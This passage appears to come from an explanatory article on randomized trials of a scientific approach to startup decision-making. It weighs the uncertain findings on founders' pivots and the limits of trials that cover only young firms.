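The finding about pivots is less certain than the finding that founders dropped more ideas. In the first trial, trained founders pivoted more often. An earlier version of the 759-firm paper, also called *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported that trained founders pivoted less often and linked fewer pivots to better performance. The 2024 version reports that they made a few pivots rather than none or many. The researchers assigned the training at random, but the founders chose when to pivot, so the link with performance doesn't prove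 that pivoting less helped. No one knows how many of the abandoned ideas would have succeeded.

The trials compare two ways of revising a rough plan, and no group worked from a full plan. They also cover only young firms, whose founders can often drop an idea before they have spent much on it. The managers of a half-built dam might use the same method and find that their theory was wrong, but they would already have spent much of the money.
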